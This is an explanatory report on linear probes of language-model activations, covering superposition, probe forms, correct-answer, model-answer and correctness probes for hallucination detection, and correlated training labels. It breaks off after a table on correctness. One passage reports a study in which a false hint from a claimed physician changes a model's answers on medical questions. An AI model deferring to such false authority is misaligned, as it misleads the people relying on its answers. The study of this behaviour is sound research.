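# Reading several signals from one activation with a linear probe: correct answers, hallucinated answers and what the probe recovers

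## What does a linear probe read, and what decides which signal it finds?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numerical state to find out what information that state holds. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image classification networks and compared them to thermometers, because they measure a network without changing it. Researchers have since used probes to study language models, particularly their false answers. When a model is about to answer a question incorrectly, one probe can often recover that wrong answer from the model's internal state, and a second probe can often recover the correct answer from the same state. The two probes differ in the labels they were trained on.

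### The state

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). Each of these components computes an update and adds it to the existing vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

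The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a channel between layers, since whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something in between cancels it. From here on, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers; Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). A twenty-token question therefore produces 640 activations in the Llama model, and a probe usually reads one of them.

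The better place to look for information in the vector is in directions, which are weighted sums over all its entries. In general, no single entry stands for something like "Canberra". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. One vector can carry information in many directions at once, possibly more than it has entries, an idea known as superposition.

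### The classifier

Three forms of linear probe are common. The binary logistic probe answers a yes-or-no question:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The number b is a constant offset, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used this form to estimate, token by token, whether a model's text had strayed from its source. On a model with 4,096-entry activations, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. The list w is also the probe direction. The score rises as the activation moves along w and stays the same when the activation moves at right angles to w.

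A k-class logistic probe chooses among k answers, using one weight vector per class. It computes k scores, w₁ · h + b₁ through wₖ · h + bₖ, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function can convert these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

Linear regression, the remaining form, outputs the number w · h + b. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used it to read a digit from a model that was adding three-digit numbers, rounding the output to the nearest integer. It did badly at every layer, while a ten-class logistic probe on the same activations did well. This is probably because regression needs the digits 0 to 9 to lie in order along one direction, and in this model's deeper layers they formed something closer to a circle. The ten-class probe only needs each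 digit's cluster to stick out in some direction of its own. So a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong form.

Some researchers compute w without fitting. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the difference between the average activation for questions that a model went on to answer correctly and the average for questions it got wrong. With 10,000 stored activations, this took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and as few as 160 examples gave a robust probe.

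In all these cases the model is frozen. The researcher runs it over the questions, stores the activations and fits the probe to the stored copies, so training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe can, however, fit accidental patterns in the data. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), it had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. With that many weights and so few examples, a linear classifier will fit the training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on examples it did not train on is informative. That study therefore split the data into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. It then reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless labels would get. With more data, a single split is enough. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) trained on 10,000 trivia questions,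 used 1,000 others to choose the layer, and kept 17,944 for the test.

Accuracy is the natural score for a k-class probe, and guessing scores 1/k when the classes are equally common. For a yes-or-no probe, accuracy can mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that always outputs "right" is 90% accurate but useless. Most papers therefore report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers get scores of 2.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers get 0.5 and −1.0. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The constant probe gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

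### One vector, three sets of labels

Ask a model for the capital of Australia, and suppose that it answers "Sydney". Three different labels now fit the activation that the researcher stored. The correct-answer label is Canberra. The model-answer label is Sydney. The correctness label is "wrong", and it names no city at all. Here is the same exercise for an imaginary model and three questions:

| Question | Stored activation | Correct-answer label | Model-answer label | Correctness label |
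|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | h₁ | Canberra | Sydney | wrong |
| Capital of France? | h₂ | Paris | Paris | right |
| Capital of Turkey? | h₃ | Ankara | Istanbul | wrong |

Pair the activations with any one of the last three columns and you have a training set. The vectors are identical in all three, down to the last decimal. What comes out is a correct-answer probe, a model-answer probe or a correctness probe, each with weights of its own. This is the sense in which a linear probe is versatile, and Alain and Bengio already remarked in 2016 that nothing ties a probe to the labels the network itself was trained on. (Whether one set of weights could serve two targets at once is another matter.)

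Two recent experiments follow this recipe closely. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) took one activation per question at each layer. They paired it with the true option in one dataset and with the option the model chose in another, then trained a k-class probe on each. Sun and colleagues did the same for sums and added the correctness label. A k-class probe needs a short, fixed list of classes, so Park, Pyun and Jo used the few answer options, and Sun and colleagues used the ten possible first digits of a sum. In the multiple-choice version, the label for the Australian question would be something like "option 2", so the probe has to pick an option from the list in the prompt without producing the word "Canberra".

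When the model answers correctly, its answer and the correct answer are the same, so the example can't be used to distinguish a correct-answer probe from a model-answer probe. Only error trials, where the model answers incorrectly, can separate the two. If a model is right on 90% of its questions, a probe that has only learned to copy the model's answer will score 90% as a correct-answer probe, but zero on the error trials. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues built a set of 800 sums that the model got right about half the time, so a probe that only copied the model's answer would score about 50%.

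Reading the correct answer from the activation when the model gets it wrong is also more surprising than reading the model's own answer at a late layer, which is largely expected. The model's last step, the matrix that scores the vocabulary, is a linear classifier with one weight vector per token. If the answer is a single token and the model always picks the top-scoring one, that answer must be linearly readable from the last-layer activation just before it. Nothing comparable requires Canberra to be readable when the model outputs Sydney.

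A successful probe shows that a signal is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's values recovers it on new examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as a correlational method, so other experiments are needed to establish whether the model uses the signal.

The correctness labels also depend on the rule used to decide when an answer is right. Liang and colleagues note that papers use different rules, such as matching exact wording or matching meaning, often without stating which, and then compare results as if the rules were the same. Exact matching treats "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers even though they mean the same thing. Its labels therefore partly record formatting, and a probe trained on them may well learn formatting.

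### False, or merely unsupported

Many of these papers present their probes as hallucination detectors. This report uses Liang and colleagues' definition of a hallucination: plausible content that either conflicts with established facts or is not supported by the provided context. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any error a model makes, including failed reasoning and social bias. It also cites a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for the term.

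An answer can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which a man named Deckard can finally buy a Nubian goat for his wife, Iran. A summary in which he buys a goat in the country of Iran contradicts the text. A summary that adds that the Nubian goat is a British breed is correct about goats, but the text does not support it, so it also counts as a hallucination. Conversely, if a model is asked to answer from a passage that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is faithful to the passage but false.

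A probe for unsupported statements therefore has a different target from a probe for false ones, even if both papers have "hallucination" in the title. Unsupported statements are also harder to detect in some texts than in others. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 for a linear probe on two sets of news texts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1. On a third set, where the contradictions are logical and do not show in the wording, the same kind of probe scored 0.75.

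In the Australian example, the hallucinated answer is "Sydney". A model-answer probe identifies that answer, while a correctness probe only detects that it is wrong. Most published hallucination detectors for question answering are correctness probes.

### Where the probe reads

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a given token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The probe's position before, on or after the answer therefore limits what information it can recover.

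A probe that reads before the answer usually reads at the last token of the prompt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do this, and Sun and colleagues read at the equals sign of "327+471=". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) calls this position the "token before generating", as opposed to the "second-last token" of a finished answer, and later papers have kept the names. A model-answer probe is only interesting before the answer, because afterwards an answer such as "Sydney" is already in the text, and recovering it doesn't show what the model was going to do.

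Correctness probes work at any of these positions, but not equally well. Orgad and colleagues compared them on Mistral-7b-instruct. For trivia questions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the exact answer token ("Hartford", in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut). For mathematics problems, the three figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. One reason for the gain at the answer token is that a model that picks its tokens with some randomness can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and a probe on the prompt can't tell these runs apart.

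A probe that reads activations on or after the answer may be judging the answer text more than any knowledge the model brought to the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on twelve models in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They deleted the question, ran the model on its own answer alone and gave the resulting activations to the probe. The probe's verdict shifted a good deal in one group of cases and hardly moved in another. In the second group, which tended to involve questions about obscure subjects, the probe had therefore been relying on the answer text. It can do this because some answers contain enough to check without the question, such as one that calls Columbia "a hub for government, culture, and education" in South Carolina.

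When a model reasons at length before answering, it is even harder to tell whether a probe reads before or after the model has reached its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes one correctness probe that reads all the text before the final-answer line, another that reads only the first tokens of the reasoning, and a third that reads the complete answer. The first probe stops before the final-answer line, but the model may well have written its result several lines earlier. To assess a paper's claim that it predicts errors in advance, a reader first needs to know the exact token at which its probe reads.

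## How can one activation hold several signals at once?

An activation can hold several signals because it is the sum of the vectors that the model's components add to it. If one component adds a vector that favours Sydney and another adds one that favours Canberra, the activation contains both, mixed into the same few thousand numbers. A probe for either answer has to separate its signal from the rest.

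### Directions that add up

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the mixture as a weighted sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one feature, meaning some property of the text, and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network's activations have this form, which means that they break down into features that make sense on their own and that each feature has its own direction. Only the step from the strengths to the activation has to be linear. The network may still need a lot of nonlinear computation to work out, for example, that a text is about Australia.

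Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat reading the features back out as a separate claim. A probe with weights w gives

w · h = x₁(w · W₁) + x₂(w · W₂) + x₃(w · W₃) + …

For the probe to read x₁, w · W₁ must be 1 and the other products must be close to 0, because anything the other terms contribute is interference. So w has to be roughly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but it doesn't have to point along W₁.

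Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the Canberra direction is (1, 0) and the Sydney direction is (0.6, 0.8), which overlap because both are Australian cities. An activation with Canberra at strength 1 and Sydney at strength 2 is then (2.2, 1.6). Reading along the Canberra direction gives 2.2, more than twice the true strength. The weights (1, −0.75), which are perpendicular to the Sydney direction, give 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, the correct strength. But these weights are a quarter longer than the Canberra direction, so they pick up a quarter more of any unrelated noise.

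### What it costs to store more features than entries

An activation with 4,096 entries has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, which is probably far fewer than the number of text properties a language model has to track. A model can represent more properties by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training a small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

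Overlapping features disturb each other only when they are active together. Two features on opposite directions cancel out if both are present, but if each is independently present 20% of the time, both are present on only 4% of inputs. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a version of the same toy model with equally important features also has an intermediate regime, where the stored features overlap and the network still leaves some features out. Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such small ones.

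An entry in an activation can respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features stored at right angles in two dimensions and then rotated by 45 degrees. Both entries now respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, so they don't overlap.

Two random directions interfere little in a vector of realistic size. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. To see why, rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and an entry is typically about 1/√d in size.

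Now let m other features be active, each at strength 1. Each adds roughly 0.016 to the readout, with a random sign. Many of these contributions cancel, so the total grows with √m instead of m:

interference ≈ √(m/d)

With 100 other active features, the interference is 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 1,000 it is 0.49, and with 4,096 it is as large as the signal. The m in this formula counts only the features active in the current text, so a model could store a million features and the interference on any one readout would still be about 0.16, as long as only about a hundred were active at once. A faint signal of strength 0.1, however, would disappear in that noise.

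The square root depends on the signs being random. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 1.6 and exceed the signal. Keeping the error small even in that case takes many more entries, because k contributions of size 1/√d then add up to k/√d, which stays below a fixed error only if d grows with k². Garg and colleagues proved a version of this for m stored features of which at most k are active. Linear probes can read every feature within a fixed error if the activation has on the order of k² log m entries, and nearly that many are necessary. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) entries. Having ten times as many active features therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many entries with linear probes, and roughly ten times as many with a nonlinear decoder.

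The directions a model learns in training aren't random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines how correlations between features affect how the features are arranged. It also distinguishes linear superposition, where a weighted sum recovers a feature to within a set tolerance, from nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear decoder does. An activation may therefore hold a signal that a linear probe fails to find.

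### Several concepts in a commercial model

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built the Jacobian lens, a readout that needs no labels and has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They computed each direction by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the chance that the model produces that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They then told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" close behind. The readout switched to the rest of the word only in the last few layers.

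The researchers estimate that up to about 25 of these token directions are meaningfully active at a time, and that together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The interference formula suggests that signals this weak can still be read. Suppose 25 equally strong, nearly perpendicular signals share 10% of the squared length of a 4,096-entry activation. If the activation has length 1, each signal has strength √(0.1/25), or about 0.063. Everything else, at random angles, adds noise of about 0.016, so each signal would be about four times as strong as the noise.

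A long list of readouts can exaggerate the number of separate signals, though. When the model was silently counting the 40 characters in a line, the lens returned "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, fifty and thirty. Neighbouring numbers may well have overlapping directions, in which case a single signal for forty would raise the readouts for all of them.

### Why the losing answer can survive

A model can give a wrong answer while its activation still holds a signal for the right one. The model's last step is linear, so a token's final score is the sum of the contributions from each component. Suppose Canberra scores 5.5 and Sydney 5.0 before the last layer, which adds 1.0 to Sydney and leaves Canberra unchanged. The model answers "Sydney" because it now scores 6.0, but Canberra still scores 5.5.

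Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured these contributions in six models. The experiment used pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. The winning token at each position served as the loser at the other. The loser still got 63% to 84% of the winner's net support, while a random token got none. The support for the two tokens came largely from different components. The overlap figures imply that they shared about four to eight of their sixteen strongest promoters. Neither token had to be a true answer, so this is evidence about competition in general and not about hallucination.

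Later layers also seem to overwrite less than one might expect. In a small model built on the GPT-2 design, Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming activation accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds. Such a map can change a signal's direction, but unless it removes the signal, a weighted sum can still recover it. This possible change in direction is one reason researchers train a new probe for each layer.

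Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had already suggested, in *Overthinking the Truth*, that late layers can change which answer a model gives. They gave models a list of examples with systematically wrong labels, followed by a new case to classify. They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final matrix to an earlier activation. Accuracy was about the same as with correctly labelled examples up to a "critical layer", then fell. Switching off everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%, and switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much. Some of these heads were copying the false labels. But the gain was under three percentage points in GPT2-XL and under one in GPT-NeoX. A better answer at an earlier layer also doesn't establish that the last activation still holds it.

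*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that. The prompts contained competing values, and when the model gave the wrong one, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among about fifty candidates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found a matching asymmetry one step earlier. When the researchers copied attention outputs from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one, the right answer gained a lot and the wrong one lost little.

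Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late layers also suppress the correct answer. They asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models were close to guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token, and with somewhat lower accuracy at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues attribute the failures to components in the last two layers that suppress the correct count, a process they call "competitive decoding". Their main measure of suppression is the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct one. That gap also widens when a layer only boosts the wrong answer, so a wider gap doesn't show that the layer suppressed the correct one.

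Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) make the strongest claim against coexistence, concluding in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that a false hint erases the correct answer. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to read the correct answer from a model's activations on medical exam questions without any hint. They then applied the probes to activations on questions with a false hint from a "Board-Certified Physician". On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

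The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. The model had answered all of those questions correctly without the hint, so a probe that had learned only to read the model's own answer would also score high before the hint and near zero after it. The low score shows that the probes picked up the hinted option. To find out whether the correct option was still readable, Joswin and colleagues would have had to train new probes on the hinted activations.

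### Why a weighted sum is often enough

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain why weighted sums can recover information from transformers despite their many nonlinear steps. Their explanation is based on how the parts of a transformer exchange information. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, attention copies information from it through linear maps, the model applies the same parameters at every position, and a linear map computes the token scores. They then consider any feature that occurs in more than one context and that one of these linear maps can read.

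The reader computes w · h, where w is a fixed vector and h is the activation. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, w · h must be the same in both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information this reader uses therefore lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

The theorem's weak point is that it defines a feature as linearly readable. It therefore shows what form such features take, but not which features qualify. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that work through nonlinear steps, such as the step in attention that determines which tokens are used.

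Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock with 97 hours), but replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So how a model encodes a signal seems to depend partly on the component that uses it.

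This may explain why a linear probe might be able to read an answer that doesn't get the highest score. A component that directly raises Canberra's score has to write along the direction that the final matrix uses to compute that score, whether or not Canberra's score ends up highest. The argument doesn't cover knowledge that no component has yet turned into support for a particular token.

A linearly readable feature can also span more than one dimension. The numbers modulo 97 can lie on a circle, much as the digits did in the addition experiment, with n at the point (cos θₙ, sin θₙ) and θₙ = 360° × n/97. One direction isn't enough to read n, because every number except 0 shares its cosine with another number. A 97-class probe can read n from both dimensions. If the weights for class k are (cos θₖ, sin θₖ), the score for that class is cos(θₙ − θₖ), which is highest when k = n.

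Such a code is more fragile when it has many values. Interference of 0.16 in each of the two dimensions typically moves a point on a circle of radius 1 by about 9 degrees. Ten digits on the circle would be 36 degrees apart, so the probe would usually still pick the right one. Ninety-seven numbers would be less than 4 degrees apart, and the probe would usually pick the wrong one unless the model also stored the numbers on a second circle in a different order.

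## Can one probe separate two signals, or does each need its own direction?

Each set of probe weights turns an activation into one number, so recovering two independent signals takes two sets of weights. Both can be trained with the same procedure on the same stored activations, but only if the data include enough cases where the two signals differ.

### Two weight vectors for two signals

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the weights have to differ. Let a be the unknown strength of the Canberra signal and b the unknown strength of the Sydney signal:

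h = a·u + b·v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

This gives h = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). As before, reading along u gives the mixture a + 0.6b, while the weights (1, −0.75) give a alone. The Sydney signal needs different weights, (0, 1.25), which are perpendicular to u and give b alone.

Such weights exist unless u and v lie along the same line, but they get longer as the two directions get closer, which makes the probe's output noisier. Here the cosine between u and v is 0.6 and the weights have length 1.25. At a cosine of 0.95, they would have length 3.2.

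The angle between two probes can also differ from the angle between the directions that store the signals. The cosine between the signal directions u and v is 0.6, but the cosine between the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) is −0.6. So if a correct-answer probe and a model-answer probe point away from each other, a researcher can't infer that the model stores the two answers in directions that do the same.

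In practice nobody knows u and v in advance, and the researcher has to estimate the weights from labelled examples. Linear discriminant analysis does this with a formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The covariance matrix Σ records how the entries vary together among examples with the same label. Suppose the label a and the other signal b are each +1 or −1, independently of each other. The two averages then differ only along u. Examples with the same label still spread out along v because b varies, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions with a lot of spread. With very little noise, the result is a multiple of (1, −0.75). A probe that uses only the difference between the averages, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, lacks this correction and would output a + 0.6b.

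Logistic regression has no explicit correction, but it can end up with the same weights. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) notes that if a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression approaches the widest-margin classifier, given unlimited training and some mild conditions. This classifier's boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Without noise, the activations in the example are (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8) when a is +1, and (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8) when a is −1. The widest-margin boundary runs parallel to v, so its weights are again a multiple of (1, −0.75).

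### Why one score cannot give both

Suppose a probe reads along u and outputs 2.2. The strengths could be a = 1 and b = 2, or a = 1.6 and b = 1, or a = 2.2 and b = 0. Other weights would only change which pairs give the same output.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, state this as a theorem about two sources of knowledge. When a prompt includes a passage, a model can take its answer from the passage (context knowledge) or from what it learned in training (parametric knowledge). Islam and colleagues write the activation as

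h = c·u_c + p·u_p + ξ

where c and p are the contributions of the two sources, u_c and u_p are perpendicular directions of length 1, and ξ is noise at right angles to both. A probe with weights w then outputs

s = c(w · u_c) + p(w · u_p)

If w · u_c and w · u_p are both nonzero, raising c by any amount δ and lowering p by δ(w · u_c)/(w · u_p) leaves s unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of c and p fit any one score. This is what Islam and colleagues mean when they call the contributions non-identifiable from a rank-1 probe, which is a probe with a single direction. If only w · u_c is zero, s determines p exactly but carries no information about c. The reverse holds if only w · u_p is zero.

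The theorem is about strengths that can take any value. If a and b can only be +1 or −1, the mixture a + 0.6b has four possible values, 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.6, so in principle one number identifies both signals. But b alternates between +1 and −1 down that list, so no single threshold on the score recovers it. Recovering b would require dividing the scores into several bands, and moderate noise would push some scores into the wrong band.

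Minder and colleagues earlier used one direction for cases where the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge and the model answers from one of them. Islam and colleagues also wanted to cover cases where the passage supports the model's own knowledge or supplies a missing piece. They therefore looked for two directions in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B, using four question-answering datasets.

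The researchers ran each model on the same question and passage with three different instructions: ignore the passage, use only the passage, or consider it. They copied activations between these runs to find which layers affected the choice between memory and the passage. In Llama, these were layers 13 to 18. To find u_p, they started from the "consider" run, replaced only the part of the activation along a candidate direction with that part from the "ignore" run, and adjusted the direction until the model tended to answer from memory. They found u_c the same way with the passage-only run, and kept the two directions at right angles throughout. They fitted both directions on one dataset, OpenBookQA, and used them unchanged on the other three. The method is related to linear probing, but it fits the directions using the model's own output under an intervention instead of stored activations.

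Islam and colleagues tested the two directions by changing how much of the passage the model saw. The reading along u_c rose as expected, from 0.24 with no passage to 0.58 with the first 50 tokens and 0.87 with the whole passage. The reading along u_p changed less, falling from 0.82 to 0.65 and then rising to 0.85. The models leaned towards the passage on datasets with many conflicts, and towards memory on datasets where the passage mostly agreed with common knowledge.

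Islam and colleagues have weaker evidence that exactly two directions are enough. They report that two directions explain practically all the variance in the answer activations, but their formula raises each direction's spread to the fourth power, so a direction with a tenth of the largest spread counts only one ten-thousandth as much. A direction with large spread also may have nothing to do with knowledge, which is the reason they give for rejecting a standard method based on variance. They also assume that u_c and u_p are at right angles. If the model's real directions overlap, as u and v do in the example, at least one of the two readings will contain some of the other signal.

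Islam and colleagues also applied the two directions to hallucinations, meaning text that the passage doesn't support. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked such text, the average share of the reading along u_p was 0.54 for Llama's hallucinated examples and 0.51 for the others. This difference of three percentage points is small and doesn't show how well one could classify a single response, although the paper calls the result strong alignment with parametric knowledge.

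An intervention gives somewhat better support. In 450 examples, another model classified 243 of the unmodified responses as hallucinated. Resetting the u_p component to about its average in non-hallucinated text reduced this to 202, resetting only the u_c component reduced it to 221, and resetting both reduced it to 193. The reduction to 193 is clear, but the reduction to 221 is less certain. The paper gives a p-value of 0.048 for it using Fisher's exact test, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.16.

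"One probe" can recover two answers only in the sense that the same kind of probe works for both. A researcher can train it twice, with different labels, or give it several outputs, each with its own weight vector. The ten-class digit probe has ten such vectors, and a probe with a class for every combination of two yes-or-no labels has four.

### Why the training data must include disagreements

If a model is right 95% of the time, a probe meant to recover the correct answer can score 95% overall just by copying the model's answer. That probe would score 0% on the trials where the model is wrong, so the researcher has to report accuracy on those trials separately.

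Reporting results separately reveals the problem but doesn't fix the probe, because its weights depend on which cases were in the training data. If we remove the activations where a and b differ from the noise-free example, only (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8) remain. The weights that separate them with the widest margin are a multiple of (1, 0.5), which outputs a + b and so gives the two signals equal weight. When a is +1 and b is −1, the output is 0 and the probe can't classify the activation. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a and b are always equal in it.

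With some disagreements and some noise, the probe ends up in between. The table shows the result of linear discriminant analysis on the example when each signal is +1 or −1 and each entry of the activation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In both rows, the target is a and the signals agree on 95% of the test data.

| Agreement between a and b in training | Weights, rescaled | Accuracy on all test cases | Accuracy where a and b differ |
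|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, −0.54) | 97.8% | 93% |
| 95% | (1, 0.18) | 98.4% | 70% |

The probe trained on correlated signals has the higher overall accuracy. When a and b nearly always agree, b is useful extra evidence about a, and a procedure that minimises errors will use it. This probe does worse in the rare cases where a and b differ, but those are the cases of interest for a correct-answer probe, so choosing between the two probes by ordinary test accuracy would pick the wrong one.

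Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on an unintended signal even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using the intended concept alone, and that the unintended signal matches the label on the cases nearest the boundary. The probe with the widest margin will then give the unintended signal some weight, because this moves the boundary further from those cases.

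In a small example, each case is written as (strength of the concept, strength of the other signal). The positive cases are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative cases are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the concept classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both signals equally also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training settles on equal weights. That probe can't decide the new case (1, −1) and gets (1, −2) wrong. The two signals did disagree in some training cases, but only where the concept was strong. For a correct-answer probe, this suggests collecting error trials in which the correct answer is only faintly present, as well as those in which it nearly won.

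Image classifiers had the same problem with backgrounds that usually accompany an object. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed keeping the trained network and refitting only its last linear layer, in effect a new probe, on a small set of images in which background and object were uncorrelated. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, but that the refitted classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

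In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlation between labels a probe on a language model can tolerate. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In the training data, they correlated two of these to a chosen degree, for example positive sentiment with science. They trained logistic probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on 1,007 sentences without the correlation.

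When the training concepts were uncorrelated, each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on the unrelated ones. Performance stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, got worse beyond that, and dropped sharply from 0.9. Correlating the past tense with the passive voice gave much the same result.

If two yes-or-no labels are each positive half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree in 75% of cases, and 0.9 means 95%. On this evidence, a model that gets three quarters of its two-option questions right would provide usable training data, while one that gets 95% right would probably provide too few wrong answers unless the researcher added more. The highest workable correlation could well be lower for answers than for tense or sentiment, which these probes could read almost perfectly to begin with. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two fully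 correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples where the concepts differ are enough.

Being able to read two signals separately doesn't guarantee that you can change them separately. In the same study, Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without labels. Most of the features responded to only one concept, yet strengthening a feature for one concept often changed other concepts in the model's output. They did not run that experiment with probe directions, so it only suggests that probe directions might have the same problem.

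### Why correctness is harder than either answer

One might expect a correctness probe to have an easier job than a probe that has to name an answer, since it only outputs "right" or "wrong". For a linear probe it is harder. Take questions with two options, coded +1 and −1, and let t be the true option and m the model's choice. The model is right when t and m have the same sign:

| True option t | Model's choice m | Correctness |
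|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | right |
| −1 | −1 | right |
| +1 | −1 | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | wrong |

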